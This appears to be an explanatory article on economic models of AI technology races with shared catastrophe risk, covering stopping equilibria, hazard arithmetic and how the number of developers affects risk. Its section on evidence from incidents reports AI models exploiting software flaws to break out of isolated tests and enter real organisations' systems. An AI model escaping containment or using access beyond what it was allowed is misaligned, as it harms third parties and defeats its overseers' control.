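# How the number of competing developers affects shared disaster risk and safe stopping in a technology race

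## What is a technology race with a shared disaster risk?

In a technology race with a shared disaster risk, several developers (firms, laboratories or states) advance the same technology. Each earns more the further it gets ahead of the others, but advancing the technology may set off a disaster that ends everyone's gains, whoever causes it. Artificial intelligence is the main example in recent economic work on such races. In January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies described their position in similar terms at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

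Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in the development of bigger models if every other big AI company were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so." He also said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

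On 20 January Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would take coordination. Amodei, who expected AI to overtake people sooner than Hassabis did, replied, "I prefer your timelines." When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei said he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) also records his view that he and Hassabis could work it out if they were the only two competing.

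At Davos, Hassabis endorsed a conditional pause and Amodei a slower pace. The two remarks often appear as one conversation. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens its model of such a race with both remarks and quotes Amodei as saying that a slowdown would be "better for the world". In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis says this. Amodei has since moved closer to the position the paper attributes to him. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 6 December Amodei said that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*).

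Both men say they would hold back if the others did, so rivalry may be what keeps them going, and a developer with no rivals might stop sooner. A developer that stops alone loses ground and remains exposed to any disaster its rivals cause. But if each additional developer makes the race more dangerous, a crowded race might also give everyone a reason to stop earlier than a single developer would. Working out which effect is stronger requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

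### Hazard, survival and the value of a stop

The hazard is the rate at which disaster occurs, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability is the chance of getting through a given period without disaster. If the hazard is 1% a month, the survival probability is 0.99 for one month and 0.99^12, or about 0.89, for a year. The chance of disaster within the year is therefore about 11%, rather than 12%, because each month's risk applies only if disaster has not already happened. At the same hazard, the survival probability falls to about 0.55 after five years and 0.30 after ten.

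In continuous time, the cumulative risk Λ is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the survival probability is e^(−Λ). Twelve months at 1% a month give Λ = 0.12 and again a disaster chance of about 11%. The formula also works when the hazard changes. Six months at 1% a month followed by six at 3% give Λ = 0.24 and a disaster chance of about 21%.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger comes from developing the technology, and using what already exists is safe. The hazard depends on the frontier, meaning the most advanced level that any developer has reached. One can picture a threshold hidden somewhere ahead, with disaster striking when the frontier crosses it. A laggard that covers ground the leader has already survived adds no danger. (Other models let the hazard rise with the number of developers at work.)

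A developer is active while it is still advancing its technology, and its stopping date is when it ends development for good. If one of two developers stops, the hazard continues because the other is still advancing the frontier. Once the last active developer stops, the hazard drops to zero and all the developers keep earning from the technology they have. Every developer in this model advances at the same constant speed, so its stopping date determines its technology level. For example, a developer that stops in month 24 has 24 months' worth of technology.

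A stop in this sense is more drastic than anything discussed at Davos. Fudenberg and Koh treat it as permanent because rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much for a restart to be realistic. A developer in their model can only advance at full speed or leave the race, so the model applies more directly to a lasting halt than to a six-month pause.

Calculating what a developer gains by stopping requires discounting, which means counting later money for less than present money. At a discount rate of 5% a year, 100 million received a year from now is worth about 95 million today, and 5 million a year for ever is worth 5/0.05 = 100 million. A hazard acts like extra discounting, because the developer collects next year's profit only if no disaster happens first. With a permanent hazard of 1% a month, or 12% a year, the same 5 million a year is worth 5/(0.05 + 0.12), or about 29 million.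 Ending the danger would therefore raise the value of the business from about 29 million to 100 million if its profits stayed the same.

Against that, the developer gives up the extra profit that better technology would bring. Its profit rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's, as it would if the two were splitting a market according to whose product was better. Fudenberg and Koh put these pieces together in one expression for a developer's payoff:

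U = ∫ e^(−rs − Λ(s)) π(own level, rival's level) ds

Here π is the profit per unit of time, r is the discount rate and Λ(s) is the cumulative risk up to time s. The integral adds up profit over all future dates, discounting each date's profit for the delay and for the chance that disaster happens before then.

### What the last active developer would do

Each developer's best stopping date depends on what its rivals will do. The usual approach is to look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no developer could do better by changing only its own plan.

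Take an invented case with two developers, A and B, at the same level. Each earns 5 million a year, worth 100 million if the race stops now. One further step is possible. If A alone takes it and survives, A's business is worth 106 million and B's falls to 90 million. If both take it and survive, each is worth 97 million, because each one's progress eats into the other's sales. The step carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, whether one developer takes it or both do. Multiplying by the 90% chance of survival gives these expected values, in millions, with A's first:

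| | B stops | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 100, 100 | 81, 95.4 |
| A advances | 95.4, 81 | 87.3, 87.3 |

Suppose each developer must decide without seeing the other's choice. If A expects B to stop, A does better by stopping too (100 against 95.4). If A expects B to advance, A does better by advancing (87.3 against 81). Both stopping and both advancing are therefore equilibria, and two developers who would each prefer that both stop can end up racing because each expects the other to race.

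The race equilibrium disappears if each developer can see at once whether the other has stopped and respond before taking the step. The reasoning works backward from the last active developer. If A has already stopped, B compares 100 million from stopping with 95.4 million from advancing, so it stops. When both are still active, A can therefore predict that if it stops, B will too, which gives A 100 million. If A advances instead, it gets at most 95.4 million, and only if B stays put. So A stops, and B follows. The race equilibrium relied on A's fear that B would carry on alone, which B would have no reason to do.

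With three developers, the argument needs one more step. Once A stops, B and C are in the two-developer case just solved, so A can count on both to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove their version for two developers and note that the argument extends to any number. The argument depends heavily on every developer seeing every stop immediately and knowing that the others reason the same way.

The size of the risk matters as much as visibility does. If the chance of disaster in the example falls from 10% to 4%, a sole remaining developer expects 101.8 million from advancing and 100 million from stopping, so it advances. Its rival knows this and can no longer bring about a joint stop by stopping first. Stopping would leave the rival with 86.4 million, compared with 93.1 million if it also advanced. Both therefore advance, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The sole remaining developer's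 choice changes at a risk of about 5.7%, where the expected loss from disaster cancels out the 6% rise in value from advancing.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. That is the 4% case, where seeing a rival stop doesn't help and only a binding agreement or an outside rule would. The 10% case is a coordination problem, in which each wants to stop provided the other does, so good information may be enough. Fudenberg and Koh's race can change from the first case to the second as the technology advances and the hazard overtakes the proportional gain in profit. The change happens at the frozen-rival ceiling, the level at which a developer would stop even if its equally advanced rival never moved again. The remarks at Davos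 fit either case, because a chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also favour a pause that bound everyone. Saying "I would stop if they did" therefore doesn't show whether he would stop on seeing the others do so.

### Three ways a race can end sooner

When several developers compete, "the race ends sooner" can mean that one developer quits early, that the final frontier is lower, or that a disaster happens early. These outcomes have very different consequences for safety. The phrase is fairly clear with a single developer, because there is only one stopping date.

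Suppose that two developers face a hazard of 1% a month, that the hazard depends only on the frontier, and that both plan to stop in month 24. The chance of disaster before they finish is 21%. If one developer exits early, in month 12, and the other continues to month 24, the chance is still 21%, because the frontier advances just as far. If the hazard had depended on the number of active developers, the exit would have reduced the risk, though how much would depend on what the remaining developer then did.

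In this example, a lower final frontier reduces the danger. If the last active developer stops in month 18, the chance of disaster falls to 16%, whether its rival left in month 3 or month 17. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the model where stops are immediately visible, the two developers in equilibrium either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different dates below it. In their worked example, the developers stop at different dates once a small technical lead wins a large share of the market.

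The race can also end because disaster strikes before anyone has stopped. If the plan to stop in month 24 stays the same but the hazard triples to 3% a month, the average length of the race falls from about 21 months to about 17, and the chance of disaster rises from 21% to 51%. A shorter average race therefore does not imply more cautious developers or a lower risk. If nobody ever stops, disaster is certain at any constant hazard above zero, and a higher hazard makes it happen sooner on average. When news of a rival's stop travels slowly enough, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which nobody ever stops.

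A claim that rivals end a race sooner should specify which developers' stopping dates change and whether the frontier ends up lower. Early exits are the easiest to observe from outside, but they are the least informative about risk when only the frontier matters.

### Whose losses count

Economic models of these races usually assume that developers seek profit and count only their own losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only loss from a disaster is that the developers' profits fall to zero permanently. Fudenberg and Koh mainly interpret such a disaster as the extinction of the industry and cite loss of control over AI as an example, but developers in the model do not consider harm to anyone else.

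This matters for the comparison with a single developer, because a firm with no rivals would still risk other people's safety. In the two-developer example, a 6% rise in value was enough to justify a risk of disaster of up to about 5.7%. If the disaster would also cost the public 1,000 million, someone who counted that loss as well as the developer's own would accept a risk of only about 0.5% for the same gain. The models also leave out what customers and patients would gain from better technology, which could justify going further, so the single developer may stop either too late or too early for the public. Its stopping date is a benchmark for the effect of rivalry, and rivals who stop before it may still stop too late.

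Hassabis and Amodei both spoke at Davos as if they cared about more than profit. In these models, a developer that gives some weight to the public's losses behaves like one facing a higher hazard, so it wants to stop earlier. It still has to account for rivals that may ignore those losses.

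## How does the danger change as more developers become active?

A second developer at the same level may double the danger, leave it unchanged or raise it by an amount in between, depending on what would cause the disaster. If the danger lies in the technology itself, two developers at the same level create no more danger than one. If it lies in each developer's own mistakes, such as a badly sealed test or a stolen model, every additional developer adds another source of danger. The ratio of the crowded hazard (several developers active at the same frontier) to the solo hazard (only one active) is 1 in the first case and equals the number of developers in the second.

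### One hidden threshold or several

The main model of Fudenberg and Koh has a frontier-only hazard, which fits a single hidden threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 100 months' worth of technology. The chance of crossing it in the first month is 1 in 100. After 50 safe months, it must lie in the remaining 50, so the chance for the next month is 1 in 50. In general, the hazard at technology level x is f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies below x and f(x) is its density there. The hazard stays constant only if the threshold is exponentially distributed, in which case safe progress so far is no evidence of how close the threshold is.

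A second developer at the same level adds no danger if both developers face the same threshold, because they cross it at the same moment. If they use different methods with independent thresholds, their hazards add. Two hazards of 1% a month, for example, combine to 2% a month, because the race ends when either developer crosses its threshold.

Under full additivity, λ(t,k) = kλ(t,1), where λ(t,k) is the hazard with k developers active at level t. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh assume only that the hazard never falls as the number of active developers rises, which allows for full additivity, a frontier-only hazard and everything in between.

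### A fixed total or a fixed amount each

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that each push their own frontier and choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all. Gan's main version divides a fixed industry total among N developers:

industry hazard = (1/N) × [H(x₁) + … + H(x_N)]

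H(x) is the industry's cumulative hazard when every developer devotes a share x of its compute to research. With three developers at full speed, the hazard is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would also be 75% with one developer or five at that speed. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate.

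The fixed total lets Gan study how the number of rivals changes incentives without assuming that the number also changes the danger. Gan states that it does not estimate how another frontier would change the physical risk. A fixed total would be physically accurate if the industry had a set number of dangerous experiments to run and the developers divided them among themselves.

Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the three-developer total. If everyone kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 37% with one developer, 75% with three and 90% with five. Gan's results differ from these because the speed in his calculations changes with the number of rivals.

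The earlier example had a solo hazard of 1% a month and a planned stop in month 24. Applied to it, the different forms give these chances of disaster:

| | Frontier-only | Fixed industry total | Fixed amount per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Two developers, both to month 24 | 21% | 21% | 38% |
| Two developers, one leaves in month 12 | 21% | 16% | 30% |
| Five developers, all to month 24 | 21% | 21% | 70% |

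A fixed amount per developer is the same as full additivity when all developers advance together. A fixed total matches the frontier-only hazard until a developer leaves. Under this fixed total, two developers each contribute 0.5% a month, and if one leaves, the other still contributes only 0.5%. Dropping out therefore reduces the danger, even though the danger would have been no lower if the developer that left had never existed. For this reason, the fixed total is better suited to comparing industries of different sizes than to following one race as developers leave it.

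### Independent failures and shared causes

Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the same cause would make all five fail at once, the chance is 5%.

A shared flaw doesn't always bring the figure down to 5%, because the developers may not all trigger it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method used by all five developers has a flaw, and each developer has an independent 50% chance of triggering it if it exists. Each developer still has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, but the chance that at least one does is 9.7%, because more developers mean more chances to trigger the flaw.

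Reliability engineers often handle such mixtures by splitting a component's failure rate into a shared part and a part of its own. Applied to a race, with c as the shared fraction of the solo hazard, this gives

λ(t,k) = λ(t,1) × [c + (1 − c)k]

The hazard ranges from fully additive at c = 0 to frontier-only at c = 1. If half the solo hazard is shared (c = 0.5), five developers produce three times the hazard of one. In the 24-month example, the chance of disaster is then 51%, compared with the table's 21% for a frontier-only hazard and 70% for a fully additive one.

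*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes technological similarity in a model of two firms deciding when to release an AI system. Each firm's system has the same probability u of being unsafe, with a correlation ρ between the two. At ρ = 0 the risks are independent, and at ρ = 1 the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The probability that both are unsafe is u² + ρu(1 − u), so the probability that at least one is unsafe is u + (1 − ρ)u(1 − u). For u = 5%, the probability of at least one unsafe system is 9.75% at ρ = 0, 7.4% at ρ = 0.5 and 5% at ρ = 1.

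Choi and colleagues use the correlation to study release dates. A firm that releases first gains a lasting market advantage, which is most valuable when its rival's product also turns out to be safe. More similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, which strengthens the temptation to release too early. Similarity can therefore reduce the danger from a given pair of releases while making a premature release more likely.

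It also lets each firm learn from the other. Take u = 5% and ρ = 0.5, and suppose a private test catches half of all unsafe systems. A clean test lowers a firm's estimate of its own risk from 5% to 2.6%. If its rival has also released a system safely, the estimate falls to 1.3%. If the rival's system proved unsafe, the estimate rises to 36% despite the clean test. In this model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, and its rival is still in business to learn from the accident. In a race where a disaster ends everyone's gains, developers can learn usefully only from safe releases and near misses.

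### Danger that remains after a stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, all danger ends when the last developer stops. Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and builds up with each gain in capability. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and builds up month by month. In Gan's baseline, each accounts for half of the total hazard when development runs at full speed. A pause ends the step hazard at once. The state hazard continues but shrinks as safety research progresses.

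In the 24-month example, suppose half of the 1% monthly hazard comes from having the technology. Stopping in month 24 then leaves a hazard of 0.5% a month. With no progress on safety, the chance of disaster by month 60 is 34%, compared with 21% if stopping ends all danger. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard to about 36% of its previous level. If that rate applied from the stop onward, the cumulative chance of disaster would level off at about 26%.

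*Racing to Ruin* also has an extension in which the hazard stays permanently at the level it had reached when the last developer stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a less bleak version, in which safety improves over time and the hazard depends on how far the frontier, the higher of two firms' capabilities, is ahead of safety. A second firm at the same level therefore still adds no hazard. A pause gives safety time to catch up, and the danger ends only when it does.

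The number of active developers can understate the danger when just having the technology is risky. A developer that has stopped may still have a powerful model that others could steal or misuse. If three developers have such models and two stop, only one is still advancing, but there are still three models to guard.

An incident in April 2026 shows how this kind of danger can arise without further development. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. Anthropic considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, but the group reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity purposes.

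### New compute or divided compute

In Gan's model, each added developer has its own compute, so the industry's total compute grows with the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed amount of resources among more firms. In this model, having more firms increases risk because they shift those resources toward speed.

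Even if incentives stayed the same, dividing the compute would slow each developer down. Gan assumes that four times the research compute makes progress only twice as fast. A developer with half its former compute would then advance at about 71% of its former speed and take 34 months instead of 24 to reach the same level. This calculation treats compute as constant, whereas in Gan's model it doubles every six months.

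If the danger comes only from each step forward, the overall risk by the time the race reaches that level is the same whether the second developer brings new compute or takes half of the first one's. In both cases, the chance of disaster is 21% if only advances at the frontier are hazardous and 38% if the two developers' risks add fully. Dividing the compute spreads the risk over ten more months. Those months would add danger if merely having the technology is hazardous, but they would also allow more safety research.

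### Evidence from AI models and incidents

No one has measured the ratio of the hazard from AI with several active developers to the hazard with only one. Measuring it directly would require data on disasters, or at least serious near misses, from comparable periods with different numbers of developers at the same frontier. Indirect evidence comes from tests of whether different developers' models make the same mistakes, and from security incidents in 2026.

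The tests suggest that errors by models from separate companies are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. After accounting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed only about two percentage points more often than models from different developers. More accurate models agreed more often, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

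Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models share wrong answers, because some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using other models to estimate how attractive each wrong answer is. They compared 38 models and found that pairs with less similar writing patterns shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. In their view, the number of providers is a poor indicator of whether models will fail together.

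*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The true similarity is probably lower, because each error is the forecast minus an outcome that is the same for every model. Even unrelated forecasts would tend to miss in the same direction when the outcome is surprising.

A wrong answer in a test is also very different from a disaster. If dangerous failures follow the same pattern, each extra developer adds less than a full share of hazard. However, the hazard each developer poses alone may be higher, because developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, and a checker with the same blind spots will miss the same problems.

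The security incidents include both independent and shared failures. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. This was a failure of one developer's own safeguards, and the danger of such failures grows with the number of developers.

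Other incidents that summer had a common cause. Irregular, a contractor that runs cybersecurity tests for several developers, had left test machines connected to the internet while the models were told they had no access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI acknowledged an incident caused by a misconfiguration at Irregular, and *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) covers Meta's. An Irregular spokesperson said all three companies had encountered "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

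One contractor's mistake thus led to separate break-ins by three developers' models. This resembles the shared flaw in the five-developer example, where each additional user adds another chance of triggering it. Shared tools create similar exposure outside testing. In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that a breach of one service, the OpenCode Console, might expose access keys belonging to users of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

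Rivals can also help each other find problems. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three of its incidents within two days of starting, although the earliest dated from April. If such warnings prevent enough accidents, an additional developer could lower the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh's additive version rules this out by assumption.

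These reports don't provide enough data to estimate each developer's hazard. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the runs it reviewed, but comparing developers would require similar counts from the others, and Irregular would not say whether more of its clients were affected. The incidents fit a mixture of shared and separate causes better than either extreme, but they don't show how large each part is. The mixture probably also depends on the type of disaster. A flaw in a training method that everyone uses would make the hazard nearly frontier-only, while thefts and failed containment would make it closer to additive.

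## How far do rivals go compared with a single developer, if each can see the others stop?

When the danger depends only on the frontier, a second developer at the same level adds no danger, so rivalry can change the risk only by changing how far the developers go before they stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's baseline model, two rivals always go at least as far as one of them would if the other were stuck at the start, and they usually go further. How much further is limited, because each developer sees the other stop and responds.

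As in the earlier set-up, the baseline has two identical developers who advance at the same constant speed and cannot restart after stopping. A developer therefore reaches level 3 after three units of time. The hazard λ never falls as the frontier advances, and both developers know in advance how it will change.

### When one more step is worth the risk

Take a developer whose rival has already stopped. If it stops as well, the danger ends and it earns its current profit π for ever, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of r. Suppose it continues for a short time h instead. Its profit grows by a proportion g × h, where g is the proportional gain: the rate at which better technology raises its profit while the rival stands still. (The paper writes this as D log π.) The business becomes more valuable by g × h × π/r, but there is a chance of λ × h that disaster destroys the whole π/r. Continuing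 pays as long as

g > λ

and the developer should stop when the hazard catches up with the gain. If another month of development would raise profit by 2%, for instance, a hazard of up to about 2% a month is worth accepting.

The full payoff formula gives the same rule. The value of continuing alone from level t to level T, and then stopping, is

R(T) = ∫ₜᵀ e^(−r(s−t) − Λ(s)) π ds + e^(−r(T−t) − Λ(T)) × π/r

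with the cumulative risk Λ counted from level t. Differentiating with respect to T gives

dR/dT = e^(−r(T−t) − Λ(T)) × (π/r) × (g − λ)

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the value rises while g exceeds λ and falls once λ exceeds g. Fudenberg and Koh assume that g − λ falls steadily as a developer pulls away from a rival that stands still, so the value cannot peak a second time.

The discount rate has no effect on the stopping level. A more patient developer has more to lose from a disaster, but it also has more to gain from better technology, and the two effects cancel. Impatience therefore does not explain why developers go too far in this model.

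The rule also compares proportions, not sums of money. A developer with a small business has little to lose, so a small extra profit is enough to justify a large risk.

### The floor and the ceiling

The proportional gain depends on the rival's position, and two positions give the model's two benchmarks. The single-developer floor is the level at which the hazard reaches the proportional gain when the rival is still at the starting level. The frozen-rival ceiling is the level at which this happens when the rival is at the same level as the developer.

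The ceiling comes from assuming that every further step will give a developer a lead. This is optimistic, because in a real race the rival would be advancing too. If a developer wants to stop even on that assumption, it has no good reason to continue.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a rival's progress never lowers a developer's proportional gain (economists call this log-supermodularity). The gain is therefore at least as large against a rival level with the developer as against one stuck at the start, so the ceiling can't be below the floor. Both proofs that every equilibrium frontier lies between the floor and the ceiling rely on this assumption.

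The proof that the frontier can't pass the ceiling works backward from the last active developer, as in the earlier two-developer example. Suppose the race has reached the ceiling safely and only developer B is still active. Developer A stopped at the ceiling or earlier, so B's gain from continuing is no larger than it would be against a level rival. At the ceiling, even the gain against a level rival no longer exceeds the hazard, so B stops at once.

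If both are active at the ceiling, A therefore knows that B will follow if A stops. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B stands still and the danger ends as soon as A stops. The ceiling is calculated from this best case, and even then A does better by stopping now. The actual outcome of continuing can only be worse, since B might advance and take some of A's profit, or keep the danger going after A has stopped. So A stops, and B does too.

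If A stops below the floor, B continues at least to the floor. A is at or above the starting level, so B's gain is at least as large as in the calculation behind the floor and still exceeds the hazard.

The only remaining possibility is that both stop at the same moment below the floor, and this is unstable. If A expects B to stop at level 1, A does better by waiting an instant, seeing B stop and then continuing alone with a growing lead. B has the same incentive. Choosing stopping dates at random doesn't help. Two independent random dates can coincide with positive probability only if both developers give some particular date a positive probability, and then either would gain by moving its own date slightly later.

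Visibility therefore makes stopping safe at the ceiling, because a developer that sees its rival stop there will stop too. Below the ceiling it has the opposite effect, because the developer will take advantage of its rival's stop.

The same reasoning gives the upper limit for any number of developers, and Fudenberg and Koh prove it by induction in their online appendix. They prove the lower limit only for two developers.

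### What rivalry adds in a contest for customers

Fudenberg and Koh's leading example is a contest in which each developer earns a share of a prize:

π = A₀e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy))

Here x is the developer's own technology level and y is its rival's. The prize starts at A₀ and grows at rate β with the developer's own level. The developer's market share depends on its lead, and γ measures how strongly customers respond to that lead. At γ = 0, the two always split the market equally. At γ = 1, a developer one level ahead has 73% of the market, and one two levels ahead has 88%.

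The proportional gain works out as

g = β + γ × (1 − own share)

because a developer can win only the customers it doesn't already have. Take β = 0.3, γ = 1 and a hazard of 0.2e^(0.4t), which Fudenberg and Koh use for illustration and not as estimates for any real technology. Two level rivals each have half the market, so the gain is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 when e^(0.4t) = 4, which puts the ceiling at ln(4)/0.4 = 3.47.

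With this form of hazard, the cumulative risk up to a stopping level T is (λ(T) − λ(0))/0.4. At the ceiling it is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1.5, which gives a 78% chance of disaster. When the rival is stuck at the start, the gain at level t is 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1). The hazard rises to equal this gain at level 1.91, and the chance of disaster up to that level is 44%.

Fudenberg and Koh call the floor the stopping point of a monopolist, but their monopolist still has a rival. The stuck developer starts with half the market and still has 13% when the leader reaches level 1.91. The leader continues partly to win those customers. A developer with no rival already has the whole market, so its proportional gain is only β = 0.3. It would stop at ln(1.5)/0.4 = 1.01, with a 22% chance of disaster.

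The paper doesn't calculate results for a single developer or for more than two, but its formula extends easily to both. With n neck-and-neck developers, each has a share of 1/n, and the gain is β + γ(1 − 1/n). The table's rows for no rival, three developers and five developers use this extension.

| | Proportional gain at the stop | Stopping level | Chance of disaster if reached |
|---|---|---|---|
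| No rival at all | 0.30 | 1.01 | 22% |
| Rival stuck at the start (floor) | 0.43 | 1.91 | 44% |
| Two neck and neck (ceiling) | 0.80 | 3.47 | 78% |
| Three neck and neck (ceiling) | 0.97 | 3.94 | 85% |
| Five neck and neck (ceiling) | 1.10 | 4.26 | 89% |

The first rival causes most of the increase. Each further developer has less effect, because a developer with a third of the market has only slightly more to win than one with half. However many rivals there were, the gain would stay below 1.3, the ceiling below 4.68 and the chance of disaster below 94%. The figures for three and five developers are upper limits, and they might stop earlier than these figures suggest.

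The answer depends heavily on what counts as a "single developer". Two rivals who reach their ceiling face 3.5 times the chance of disaster that a developer with no rival would accept, but less than twice the chance that a developer with a stuck rival would accept. The second comparison leaves out part of the effect of rivalry, because the stuck rival is still a competitor. The first comparison is more relevant for deciding whether a technology should have one developer or two.

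If a common rule instead set one stopping level for both developers, they would share the market equally throughout. Advancing could not win either of them customers, so only the growth of the prize would matter, and their best stopping level would be 1.01, the same as for a developer with no rival. At a discount rate of 0.1, each would expect 5.27 times the starting prize A₀ under this rule, compared with 3.64 times if they raced to the ceiling. Without the rule, they would not both stop at 1.01 even if they could see each other stop, because if one stopped there, the other would continue to about 2.34.

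A technology that looks more dangerous from the start can end up less likely to cause a disaster. If the starting hazard were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the two developers' ceiling would fall from 3.47 to 1.73, and the chance of disaster by the ceiling would fall from 78% to 63%. The higher hazard alone would make disaster more likely, but stopping earlier more than offsets it. This result depends on the developers knowing the hazard accurately.

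### Why rivals sometimes stop at different times

In equilibrium, the two developers stop either together at the ceiling or separately below it. Fudenberg and Koh rule out a joint stop below the ceiling because either developer would rather wait and continue alone. A developer also would not stop early if its rival were going to continue to the ceiling, because it would lose customers without reducing the danger.

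Stopping first makes sense only if it brings the rival's stop forward. In the contest, the survivor gains customers as it pulls ahead, which leaves it fewer still to win. Its proportional gain falls, and it stops before the ceiling. The question for the first developer is whether the shorter period of danger is worth the customers it gives up. For the example with γ = 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, the formulas give these results:

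| First developer stops at | Rival continues to | First developer's payoff, as a multiple of A₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.64 |

Each developer does better by stopping later, all the way up to the ceiling, so neither wants to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if stopping at the ceiling is better than stopping first at any earlier level, the two developers stop together at the ceiling in every equilibrium. The 78% chance of disaster is therefore the model's prediction for this example, not just an upper limit.

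With the other values unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh find that the developers no longer stop at the same point once customers respond strongly enough to a lead (γ above about 1.8). At γ = 3, the ceiling rises to 5.49, but in the equilibrium where one developer is expected to stop first, it stops at about 3.9 and its rival at about 4.2. The rival stops soon after because a small lead is enough to win most of the market, which leaves little to gain from going further. The chance of disaster is about 89%, compared with 98% at the ceiling.

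So fiercer competition raises the ceiling more than it raises the frontier. It also lowers the floor, from 1.91 at γ = 1 to 1.38 at γ = 3, because a developer whose rival is stuck wins nearly the whole market early on. The gap between the floor and the ceiling is therefore a poor measure of the damage from rivalry.

### When a level rival changes little

Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Better technology lowers a firm's production costs. In one version, costs start at 1 and fall continuously at a rate of 100% per unit of time, customers will pay at most 5, and the hazard is constant at 0.5. The floor is 0.511 and the ceiling is 0.588. If the developers reach those levels, the chances of disaster are 23% and 25%, so the risk is nearly the same whether the rival is level or stuck at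 the start.

Whether there is a rival at all matters much more. The standard formula for a monopolist's profit gives a proportional gain of 2c/(5 − c), where c is its cost. At the starting cost of 1, the gain is 0.5, which is no higher than the hazard, so a developer with no rival would stop immediately. A neck-and-neck duopolist's gain is 4c/(5 − c), twice as much at the same cost, because it starts with a smaller profit and a cost saving lets it take sales from its rival.

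Extending the same formula to n neck-and-neck developers gives a gain of 2nc/(5 − c), n times the monopolist's. The ceiling is 0.96 for three developers and 1.44 for five, and the chances of disaster are 38% and 51%. Unlike in the contest for customers, adding developers raises the ceiling without limit, although each new one raises it by less than the one before.

Rivalry can also lower profits without making anyone go further. Suppose that each level a developer gains raises its profit by the same proportion wherever its rival is, and that each level its rival gains lowers its profit by a fixed proportion. With a proportional gain of 0.5 and the same hazard as in the contest, each developer stops at 2.29 whether its rival is level with it or stuck at the start, so the floor and the ceiling are the same. Each loses money when the other advances, but its own next level still raises its profit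 by the same proportion.

The ceiling is therefore higher than the floor only if a closer rival makes the developer's next step more valuable relative to what it already has. The developer's losses to its rival do not themselves raise the ceiling above the floor.

### Does a rival's progress make the next step more valuable?

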